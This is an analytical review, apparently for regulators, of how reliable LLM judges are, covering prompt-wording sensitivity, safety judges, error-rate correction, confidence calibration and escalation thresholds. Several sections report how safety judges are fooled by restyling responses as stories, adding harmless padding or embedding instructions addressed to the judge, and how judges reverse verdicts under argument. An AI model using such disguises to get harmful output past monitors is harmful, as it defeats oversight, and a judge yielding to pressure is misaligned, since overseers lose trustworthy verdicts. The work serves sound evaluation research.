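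ΔJSS varied as much between judges as between tasks. On coherence, it ranged from −0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to −0.332 for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. Model size did not reliably predict stability. Among three Qwen models from the same generation, the 32-billion-parameter model lost more agreement on relevance than the 14-billion-parameter model.

A regulator should also test the complete system it intends to use, because the software around a model can affect its verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then through an agent harness, software that lets a model carry out longer tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of 50 and did not let the researchers set the temperature. Haiku's agreement with itself on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and its ΔJSS shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. Judged by the corrected measure alone, Haiku seemed more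 robust in the harness, although its verdicts had become much less reliable.

### Related models and a withdrawn first version

ΔJSS will be below zero on average if the two wordings affect a judge differently at all, so showing that it is not zero proves little. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead tested whether the average drop in JSS was larger than 0.02, a limit they set after seeing the first judge's results. When they treated the judges as independent, all four tasks passed this test.

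But seven of the 25 judges came from Alibaba. Models from one company share training data and methods, so they are likely to react similarly to particular wordings, which makes seven of them weaker evidence than seven unrelated models. After the researchers grouped the judges by the company that trained them, only coherence and factuality passed. Preference failed narrowly, and relevance failed by a wide margin.

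The same problem invalidated a claim in an earlier version of JudgeSense, which tested three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the choice of task mattered more than the choice of judge. It reached that conclusion because the three judges were similar to one another. Regulators could make the same mistake by treating agreement among several models as independent confirmation. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli that nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

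The researchers withdrew the earlier version after reviewers found worse faults. Its 75 items were written directly into the code but described as drawn from established benchmarks. When a judge had to choose between two answers, the correct one always came first, so a judge that always chose "A" would get a perfect score. One wording also reversed the meaning of the answers by asking whether a text contained errors, so that "no" meant the text was accurate. A judge that answered both wordings correctly therefore appeared to contradict itself. As a result, every judge appeared to reverse its answers at almost the same rate, which suggested that the fault was in the test and not in the models.

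The new version fixes these faults, but it still assumes that the instructions in each pair require the same judgement. Nobody outside the project checked the 40 pairs. There is little risk that "factually correct" and "accurate" differ in meaning, and anyone can inspect the wordings because the researchers published all 20. The judges included no OpenAI model, and many were small or medium-sized.

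### Rewording a policy without changing what it requires

JudgeSense rewords a one-line request, but a regulator's prompt would contain the standard itself, with its conditions and exceptions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded written safety policies, so their study comes closest to testing regulatory text. Each judge read a policy and a record of what an AI agent had done, then returned "safe" or "unsafe".

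Three annotators checked whether each rewording changed how strong the policy's requirements were, what it covered, which exceptions it allowed, who had to prove what, what happened by default or how much risk it tolerated. The researchers kept a rewording only if all three found no change on any of these points. This makes it much harder to argue that a judge changed its verdict because the policy's meaning had changed.

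Weng and colleagues changed sentence structure, words of obligation (such as "is prohibited from" for "must not") and the position of exceptions. As a control, they also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. A judge that ignored the policy would pass every paraphrase test, but its verdicts would not respond to this replacement. In the table, the three middle columns give the share of verdicts that changed, minus the judge's rate of disagreement with itself.

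| Judge | Disagreement on identical wording | Sentence structure | Words of obligation | Position of exceptions | Strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

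Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy did not change what the policy required, but for three of the five judges it had a larger effect than either of the other two changes. In one case, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called this "unsafe" every time under the original policy, but "safe" after the move of an exception that was irrelevant to the case. The second verdict was correct, so the judge would have remained wrong if the new order had not affected it.

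This result matters for financial rules because an exception often appears in a different paragraph from the rule it limits, so whoever assembles the prompt has to decide where to put the exception. Version numbers and review dates may also affect verdicts. Adding irrelevant details of this kind changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards "unsafe", though Weng and colleagues did not subtract the judges' random variation from those figures.

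For every judge, the lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any harmless rewording did, and nearly all of the changes under the lenient policy went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. The judges therefore distinguish meaningful changes from meaningless ones, though imperfectly. These figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond to both kinds of change with comparable strength.

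Half of the records drawn from the main dataset were cases where strict and lenient human labels differed, although such cases make up only about 10% of that dataset. This makes reversals more likely. But even on the clear cases, harmless rewording changed 2.7% to 6.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts, beyond their random variation.

GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge tested, changed its verdict no more often after a harmless rewording than when it judged an identical policy again. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile", partly because 31% of its reversals came on clear cases with harmless rewordings. Some of those reversals would have happened without the rewording, so the 31% is poor evidence of sensitivity to wording. The 6.3% disagreement on identical policies is a better reason for caution.

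A judge's result on one policy may not hold for another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges under the main policy and the most sensitive under a second policy that was organised differently. So a regulator that tested a judge on the rules for risk warnings would have to test it again on the Consumer Duty.

### Rewording the judged text

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) kept the judge's instructions fixed and altered the texts it assessed. Their software, from the research organisation RAND, generates paraphrases and versions that are longer, shorter or laid out differently. A person can then accept, edit or reject each one before it goes to the judge.

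In a trial with four judges scoring student essays from 1 to 6, paraphrased essays received the expected score 60% of the time on average. Unaltered essays submitted repeatedly received it only 37.5% of the time, so paraphrasing can't have been the main reason for unexpected scores. Each test used only about ten texts, so a single score could move a judge's result by ten percentage points.

Dev and colleagues found that layout changes often did more harm than paraphrases. Adding or removing blank lines between paragraphs lowered the essay figure to 35%. The samples are too small to establish the difference firmly, but layout is easy to test and varies widely between adverts. For a standard such as "clear", though, a tester would have to check that the new layout was just as readable.

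*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* ran a similar test on legal scenarios. It rewrote expert descriptions of legal problems in ordinary language and then in the language of someone in distress, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Of three leading models, at least one was almost completely robust to the rewording, while others showed significant effects. This matters to a regulator that uses an LLM to judge consumers' complaints, because a distressed customer and a lawyer may describe the same mis-sold product very differently.

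### What a test of a regulatory standard would need

No study described here has reworded an evaluative standard from a regulator's rulebook, certified that its meaning was unchanged and measured the effect on a current model. Principle-Bench rewords only the promotions. Weng and colleagues come closest, but their word substitutions replaced one expression of obligation with another, and their policies were much shorter than a rulebook. They say they cannot draw conclusions about policies with hundreds of clauses and specialised legal terms.

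Replacing an evaluative word is harder than replacing "must not". Changing "fair, clear and not misleading" to "honest, plain and accurate" could change the standard, because an advert can be accurate in every detail and still mislead, like the one for Harbour Coin. Regulators' decisions have also given the original words a meaning that their everyday synonyms lack. A safer first step would be to change only the order of the sentences, the position of exceptions and the connecting words. Lawyers could then propose substitutes for the evaluative words, and other lawyers could reject any that changed the standard.

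The test would also need far more cases than the 30 paraphrases in Principle-Bench. Weng and colleagues calculated that 200 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a rewording that changes seven more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same question does. Detecting smaller effects would take more cases. Clear and borderline adverts would need separate results, because a reversed verdict is an error on a clear advert but may reflect a real dispute about the standard on a borderline one.

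The judge would assess each advert several times under the original standard and each rewording, and also under a stricter version that should change some verdicts. With 200 adverts, four wordings and three readings of each, the test would produce 2,400 verdicts. At the 20 seconds per promotion that Sarkar's judge took, it would run in under 14 hours, and most of the cost would be the lawyers' time.

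## Harmful or harmless: safety judges on unfamiliar and altered text

Researchers have tested LLM judges on altered text far more often in AI safety than in regulation. Safety judges decide whether a language model's response is "harmful", which, like "fair", is an evaluative standard. In a 2025 test, retelling responses as stories raised the share of harmful ones that one judge missed from 12% to 36%. Adding harmless material made another judge miss all the harmful responses. A larger audit in 2026 found that judges performed close to chance, but only on texts that a different judge had already flagged.

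### How AI developers apply "harmful"

Before releasing a model, developers send it harmful requests and count how often it helps. Grading the responses is usually too much work for people. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says the company used another model to grade the responses to thousands of such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a response as safe if OpenAI's policies allow it. It warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because the policies and graders change.

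Whether a response is harmful depends partly on context. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, point out that a request about alcohol is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and acceptable elsewhere, and that violence is appropriate in fiction and journalism but less often in a general chatbot. Many responses can be hard to classify, even for people. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses and discussed every disagreement, and they still classed 108 as ambiguous or partial, though the sample deliberately included many responses on which judges had disagreed. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132 clear responses.

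Safety judges also look for content with a very low base rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the 133 million chats for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, so it wrongly flagged at most about nine per million chats. The count doesn't measure how many harmful chats it missed.

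Developers do find errors in their judges. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that some of the failures in a test of GPT-5.2 were "due to grader issues". Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes a manual review of flagged content. But a review limited to flagged responses can only lower the reported failure rate.

### New styles and deliberate disguise

A judge that did well in validation can fail later for three reasons. The new text may differ from the validation text, for example because it comes from another model. Someone may have changed the style without meaning to mislead the judge. Or someone may have written the text to obtain the wrong verdict. Labelling some of the new text will reveal errors caused by unfamiliar text or style, but an adversary can then find a disguise that the new labels do not cover.

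*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested how style and disguise affect four judges built to detect harmful responses. It used 100 responses, half of them harmful according to a majority of three people. A language model, instructed to keep the meaning, rewrote each response as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. New human labels for the rewritten responses matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so counting a judge's changed verdict as an error is much safer here than in Principle-Bench.

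In a separate test, the researchers left each response intact and added either harmless text or instructions addressed to the judge. The last three columns give the share of harmful responses that each judge called safe.

| Judge | Accuracy on originals | Missed, originals | Missed, as stories | Missed, most effective of three disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
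| LLaMA Guard 3 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The rise of 0.24 for HarmBench, or 12 of 50 harmful responses, is the largest among the 12 combinations of judge and style. Bulleted lists improved every judge's accuracy by one or two responses. The three judges that missed more harmful stories also wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, so the story style seems to have made them more lenient overall. A different cut-off for stories might recover some of the loss.

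The judges ranked differently when the responses were disguised. WildGuard was the most accurate on the original responses, so a firm that chose a judge by its accuracy on ordinary text would have chosen it, but it was also the easiest to fool. Under two of the three disguises, it classified every response as safe, including the harmful ones. HarmBench was the most robust, although a stronger version of one disguise raised its miss rate to 0.94.

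Instructions addressed to the judge hardly affected these four specialist judges. But they caused Selene Mini, a general-purpose judge with eight billion parameters, to miss 90% of the harmful responses and flag 90% of the harmless ones. If the instructions had only made it more lenient, it would have flagged very few harmless responses, so they may have confused it about which answer meant "harmful".

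These results are for small models released by early 2025. More recent models resist hidden instructions much better. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with instructions placed in outside material, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Those tests cover models carrying out tasks rather than acting as judges, and they do not cover harmless padding, which contains no instruction to resist.

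### Close to chance on flagged text

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, is a much larger audit. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both plainly and with four kinds of attack (ways to get a model to answer a request it should refuse). People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, including HarmBench and LLaMA Guard 3.

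On 2,746 responses, balanced between harmful and harmless, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. For plain requests, HarmBench correctly classified 45% of the responses from a Llama model and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model, compared with 83% in the test by Eiras and colleagues. Accuracy also varied with the attack and with the subject, such as cybercrime, harassment or misinformation, and responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

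A judge called JailJudge could barely tell harmful responses from harmless ones, so a better cut-off would not have helped it much. On the Llama model's responses, its AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Sarkar's judge, by contrast, mainly needed a different pass mark on the Consumer Duty.

The researchers attribute the poor results to unfamiliar text, but how they chose the responses probably matters at least as much. Most attempts produce an obvious refusal, so to save effort, people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless response in the audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one judge flags 400 of 10,000 responses, half of them correctly. A second judge is right on 200 of those 400 and on 9,500 of the other 9,600. Its accuracy is 50% on the flagged responses and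 97% overall.

The results on plain requests support this explanation. Responses to these requests were among the hardest to judge for the Llama model, but they should have been easy if attacks confused the judges by producing strange text. The audit did not measure recall, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT had passed.

The scale itself may account for some errors. It counts a response as harmful when the help is incomplete and heavily caveated, or when the instructions would not work. A judge built to flag only usable instructions would be marked wrong in both cases.

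The audit is still strong evidence that most flags were false alarms and that a second judge is a poor check on the first one's flags. Only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses were harmful, and about 78% were harmless (the paper swaps the two percentages). When all the other judges were wrong about a response, one judge's accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.17. If the judges made independent errors, it would have stayed at 0.54. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong.

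A judge does much better on the kind of text its users have checked it on. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on harmful compliance with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. The responses came from the same experiment in which the researchers used the judge, and had not been selected for fooling another judge.

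### Many attempts and easier test sets

One attack in the audit makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the responses. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, and its errors are independent, 1,000 harmless responses produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

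A firm that can test as many drafts as it likes against a regulator's judge has the same advantage. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of drafts that breach the standard, and its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 such drafts will pass. Real errors are not independent, so the 64% is only a guide, but a regulator should be wary of giving firms unlimited access to the judge it uses for enforcement.

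*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes collecting several flagged responses per request before declaring an attack successful. It also offers two new test sets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. The paper gives the starting figure as 57% in one place and 53% in another. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one of the four judges classified correctly.

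ReliableBench makes comparisons between models more trustworthy by leaving out the harms that judges assess poorly. That is reasonable for a researcher comparing two attacks, but not for a regulator, because a test limited to adverts that judges assess well would drop most of the cases that an evaluative standard is meant to settle. A stress test would be more useful to the regulator, provided its own experts had labelled the cases.

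### Correcting a reported failure rate

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model, and 100 of the responses are really harmful. The judge catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the 900 harmless responses, which is 90. The developer reports a failure rate of 17%, when the true rate is 10%. If the developer knows the judge's precision (80/170, or 47%) and recall (80%), the correction is simple:

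true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall = 0.17 × 0.47 / 0.80 = 0.10

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* could apply only the first step because it had no figure for recall. Here, the first step alone would give 8%, which is too low.

The correction stops working when the base rate changes, because precision changes with it. Suppose the next version of the model gives only 20 harmful responses, and the judge still catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses.

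| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 98 |
| Reported failure rate | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Corrected with the old version's precision and recall | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Corrected with recall and false positive rate | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| True failure rate | 10.0% | 2.0% |

The last correction uses the false positive rate, the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags, in place of precision:

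true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the new version, this is (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) that it remains correct when the base rate changes, as long as the judge flags harmful and harmless texts at the same rates as before.

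People must label some texts to measure the two error rates, and the number of labels limits the result's precision. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless labelled responses, Lee and colleagues' method gives the new version a 95% interval from 0 to about 10%. When harmful texts are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, so most of the labelled texts should be harmless. For the new version, their rule gives a ratio of five or six harmless responses to each harmful one.

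*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a large study of scientific peer review. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar, and the researchers measured its errors on 164 labelled pairs. Its recall was 0.871 and its false positive rate 0.032. They acknowledge assuming that these rates hold across all 65,704 pairs.

That assumption fails easily. If the style of the new version in the table raised the judge's false positive rate from 10% to 15%, the judge would flag 163 responses. The formula, still using 10%, would give a failure rate of 9%, and the developer would conclude that the model had hardly improved. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind in real data on exam answers. For one judge marking biology, recall minus the false positive rate was 0.09 on one model's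 answers and 0.38 on another's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

The formula divides by the gap between recall and the false positive rate. When that gap is only 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the result. Fiedler advises treating every estimate from such a weak judge with caution, because a better formula cannot add information missing from the judge's verdicts.

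### From harmful responses to misleading adverts

Regulators also need to validate their judges again on new text. The ASA cannot use its judge's precision and recall on alcohol adverts to correct the results of its planned studies of gambling and less healthy food. Gambling adverts have a different base rate, which changes precision, and they use different language, which may change recall and the false positive rate. For each new subject, the ASA needs a labelled sample of flagged and unflagged adverts.

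Regulators also need to know whether a judge applies their definition or the one it learned in training. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes models meant to classify content against a policy the user supplies, which is close to what a regulator would want. But Alloula and colleagues tested 13 safety judges and found that most were unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that contradicted their own. The judges that Weng and colleagues tested were more flexible, changing many verdicts when a lenient policy replaced a strict one.

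Examples in the prompt had little effect. When Alloula and colleagues tested the judges on requests in four languages, the average F1 was 0.68 without examples, 0.71 with correctly labelled examples and 0.69 with the labels swapped. Each prompt had only two to four examples, chosen at random, so a relevant past ruling with its reasons might help more. Sarkar and the ASA both put examples in their prompts, and either could run the same check by swapping "compliant" and "breach". If the verdicts did not change, the judge would not be learning the standard from the examples.

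Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared violent and criminal requests with requests for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. They conclude that judges are unreliable on the regulated topics. The consistency results only weakly support this, since five of the six judges gave the same safety verdict across translations at least 87% of the time. The disagreement between judges is more worrying. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses unsafe, reasoning that a language model should not give such advice, while GPT-4o-mini gave every response the same verdict. There were no human labels to show which judge was right, but a firm's result would have depended heavily on which judge was used.

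Findings on style and disguise are harder to apply to adverts, because advertisers have lawful reasons to choose their words. Dangerous instructions are still dangerous when retold as a story, but retelling an advert as a story may make the risks harder to notice and so change the correct verdict. New human labels for restyled adverts would therefore probably match the original labels less often than they did in *Know Thy Judge*.

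The same applies to reassuring additions. Harmless text added around a harmful response has no honest purpose, but a firm's statement that it accepts only customers who can bear a loss may be true. A regulator therefore cannot treat wording that improves a judge's score as evidence of evasion. Instructions addressed to the judge are an exception, since no customer needs to read them. A regulator could reasonably investigate any advert that contains them.

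Regulators can check many adverts against facts outside the text, which safety researchers often cannot do. If a system looked up Harbour Coin's price and gave it to the judge, the advert's omission of the 60% fall would be visible however the firm had worded it. Alloula and colleagues found some support for supplying facts. When requests depended on slang or events more recent than most of the judges' training data, a short explanation raised the average F1 by 0.06, and some weaker judges caught up with stronger ones. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. The facts have to come from somewhere other than the advertiser, though, or the firm could disguise those too.

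## Stated confidence: when a judge should refer a case to a person

An LLM judge should refer a case to a person when it cannot check a firm's claim, or when the text is of a kind it has not been tested on. Most systems decide this by comparing a confidence score with a threshold, which works only if wrong verdicts tend to get lower scores than right ones. In recent tests, the scores were usually too high, and often only slightly lower for wrong verdicts. A threshold set on labelled cases can guarantee a chosen rate of agreement with people, but only while new cases resemble the labelled ones.

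In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) criticize work with LLM judges for relying on confidence being calibrated without verifying that it is. Checking this requires only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong mark for each case.

### Asking, reading probabilities and repeating the question

A developer can get a confidence figure in three common ways. The first is to ask the judge to include one with its verdict. The second is to read the probability that the model assigned to the verdict word, such as "yes", although this is not available for some commercial models. The third is to ask the same question several times, with random variation switched on, and take the share of runs that agree with the majority, so that four matching verdicts out of five give a confidence of 80%.

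*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on students' science answers. Seven models decided whether an answer met one item of a marking guide, much as a compliance judge decides whether an advert meets one requirement. In the table, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so an AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. The ranges cover three sets of answers and two sizes of model.

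| Method | Runs per answer | Average ECE | AUC | Share of answers a school could accept at 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 1 | 0.166 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.5%–31% |
| Word probability | 1 | 0.235 | 0.56–0.66 | 0%–20% |
| Repeating | 5 | 0.229 | 0.54–0.58 | 0%–0.4% |

Asking the judge to state its confidence gave the best calibration at the lowest cost. But AUC matters more for deciding which cases to refer to a person, and it was poor for all three methods. Even gpt-oss-120b, Sarkar's main judge, averaged an AUC of only 0.67 with this method.

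The confidence scores are also mostly high. With the first two methods, 86% of scores were above 0.8, and with the third, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of answers. A firm that referred cases to a person only when confidence fell below 50% would refer almost none, so Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues advise setting the threshold based on the scores a model gives.

A judge's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still fail to show which verdicts are wrong. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters which of two chatbot answers people preferred. It was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of just 0.073. But the AUC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was 0.47, so sending the least confident fifth of its verdicts to a person would have caught no more errors than sending a random fifth.

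*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that current models' confidence still exceeded their accuracy on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) is more encouraging. Two leading models got better Brier scores than the human tester on multiple-choice questions, though newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Multiple-choice questions also have known answers, which questions about a standard like "fair" often lack.

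### What a reviewer gains when the judge withholds doubtful verdicts

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5, an older open model, grade each science answer ten times. They accepted a grade only if a required share of the runs agreed, and raised that share from 55% to 95%. The first two rows of the table give their results, and the other rows are derived from those.

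| | Two grades (correct or incorrect) | Five grades |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers the judge still graded | 98.2% → 85.6% | 92.8% → 54.0% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 77.4% → 81.1% | 59.3% → 64.1% |
| Extra answers sent to a person, per 1,000 | 126 | 388 |
| Wrong grades among them | about 60 | about 184 |
| Wrong grades in a random batch of that size | about 28 | about 158 |

With two grades, a reviewer who read the withheld answers would find about twice as many errors as in a random batch. The reviewer would have three times as many answers to read with five grades, and would do little better than if they were picked at random. This is a reason to ask a compliance judge for a pass or a fail when disagreement between runs decides which cases go to a person.

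Even under the strictest rule, 19% of the accepted two-way grades were wrong. Ten runs of one model can all make the same mistake, so repeating the grading detects only mistakes that vary between runs.

### Confident verdicts that reverse under challenge

An LLM judge can give the same verdict when asked again but change it when someone argues against it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs and state their confidence from 0 to 100. They then repeated the question, neutrally asked the judge to reconsider, or challenged the verdict. Some challenges only expressed doubt, some claimed that experts disagreed, and some gave reasons for preferring the other answer.

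Repetition changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and the neutral request changed none. The challenges reversed 49% of verdicts, and those that appealed to experts reversed 74%. Among the reversals that had a human label, 64% moved away from the answer people preferred, so the judges were mostly not correcting mistakes.

In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, and only 19.4% of verdicts changed. Some drop from the first test's 49% was inevitable, because about half of these challenges supported the judge's verdict. But if the other half had worked as well as in the first test, they alone would have changed about 24% of all verdicts. Verdicts also moved away from the answer argued for about as often as towards it. The second test therefore suggests that a challenge makes these judges more likely to change their verdicts, but not towards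 any particular answer, and much of the 49% may be due to the first test's set-up.

Dutta and Moharir combine the two effects in an Evaluation Robustness Score (ERS):

ERS = 1 − (0.5 × share of verdicts reversed + 0.5 × steering)

Steering is the increase in the share of verdicts for the favoured answer compared with the neutral request, with any decrease counted as zero. The ERS was about 0.51 in the first test and 0.903 in the second. The first score counts each reversal twice, because every reversal in that test was also a move towards the favoured answer. A judge that never changed a wrong verdict would score a perfect 1, so the ERS is informative only alongside accuracy.

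Every confidence figure in the study was between 70 and 100, so a threshold of 70 would have escalated nothing. The average before any challenge was 89, although the judges agreed with people on only 67% of the labelled pairs. Dutta and Moharir conclude that stated confidence cannot filter out unreliable verdicts. The narrow range doesn't quite prove that, since a verdict at 75 might still be more fragile than one at 95, but few people would guess where any useful threshold would be.

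Disagreement between the two judges predicted reversals better than stated confidence did. Challenges reversed 75% of verdicts on the 17 pairs where the judges had initially disagreed, and 43% on the rest. A firm could run a second model and refer cases to a person when the two disagree, though this would miss many verdicts that a challenge would reverse.

Both LLM judges were old by 2026, and the study did not test regulatory texts. Still, a regulator has good reason not to let firms argue with its LLM judge. An objection may contain new evidence that ought to change the verdict, and a person is better able to distinguish evidence from pressure.

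### Setting a threshold that guarantees agreement

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose a threshold without trusting the confidence figures to be calibrated. The figures only need to sort the cases roughly. The method has six steps:

1. Take a random sample of the cases the judge will face, have people label them, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
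2. Choose a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%.
3. List the possible thresholds in advance, from the strictest to the most lenient.
4. At the first threshold, count the cases above it (n) and the disagreements among them (k).
5. Work out an upper bound, which is the highest true rate of disagreement that would still produce k or fewer disagreements at least 10% of the time.
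6. If the bound is no more than 10%, move to the next threshold. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose a regulator has 500 labelled adverts, with these invented results:

| Threshold | Adverts above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% | Pass |
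| 0.85 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 10.4% | Fail |

The regulator keeps the confidence threshold at 0.90, accepting the judge's verdict on 40% of adverts and sending the rest to people. It does not lower the threshold to 0.85, although the observed error rate there looks low enough, because a judge with a true error rate of 10% would do that well by luck about one time in seven.

The guarantee holds because the regulator tests the thresholds in order. It can end up with a threshold that misses the target only if it accepted the first such threshold on the list, and the bound limits that to at most 10% of the samples it might have drawn. So for at least 90% of those samples, the judge will agree with people on at least 90% of the cases it keeps.

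Jung and colleagues tested this on summaries, with 500 labelled cases and 1,000 random splits of the data. Their method met a 90% target in 90.8% of the splits, and the judges kept 55.7% of the cases. Without the safety margin, the lowest threshold at which GPT-4's observed disagreement was below 10% met the target in 47.5% of the splits and kept 57.7% of the cases. The margin therefore reduced coverage by only two percentage points.

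A better confidence figure lets the judge keep more cases under the same guarantee. Jung and colleagues ran the judge five times, each time showing it a few decisions by a different person, and averaged the probabilities. Compared with asking GPT-4 for its confidence, this cut the ECE from 0.215 to 0.095 and raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.72 on chatbot answers. A regulator could do the same with past decisions by different lawyers. People also disagreed more about the cases the judges declined, where an average of 82% of annotators were in the majority, against 90% for the cases the judges kept. Reviewers will therefore get many of the contested cases, and two reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same one.

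The method also works for a chain of judges, from cheap to expensive. The tester sets each judge's threshold on the labelled cases that the earlier judges declined and divides the 10% risk among the judges. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead gives an uncertain case a second kind of evaluation before the judge declines it. It proves a similar guarantee but leaves subjective standards to future work.

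### What the guarantee assumes

The labelled cases and the future ones must come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested a mild breach of this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The thresholds still met every target in more than 90% of splits, but none of those answers was written to get past the judge. Badshah and colleagues' method held errors just under a 10% limit while keeping 25% to 98% of cases, but they warn that strategic behaviour may weaken such guarantees. If a firm learns which phrases raise the judge's confidence, its adverts will land above the threshold, and a labelled sample of ordinary adverts can't be used to estimate the error rate there. Sarkar's cascade failed in this way.

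Higher confidence should also go with fewer disagreements. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this sometimes fails even for GPT-4, and trained a separate small model to rank the judge's verdicts by reliability. They treat the failure as a threat to the guarantee. But if the tester fixes the list of thresholds in advance, the argument from the order of testing still holds. The main drawback is then lower coverage, because a cluster of disagreements at high confidence ends the search early.

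A stricter confidence threshold is less reliable at raising agreement when the judge has more options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement at pairs of thresholds. When a large Qwen model picked the best of five summaries, the stricter threshold had lower agreement in 14% of pairs. With 20 summaries, the figure was 34%. Drawing up a shortlist and then choosing from it reduced both figures to 2% or less. A regulator that asks which of 20 rules an advert breaks could split the question in the same way.

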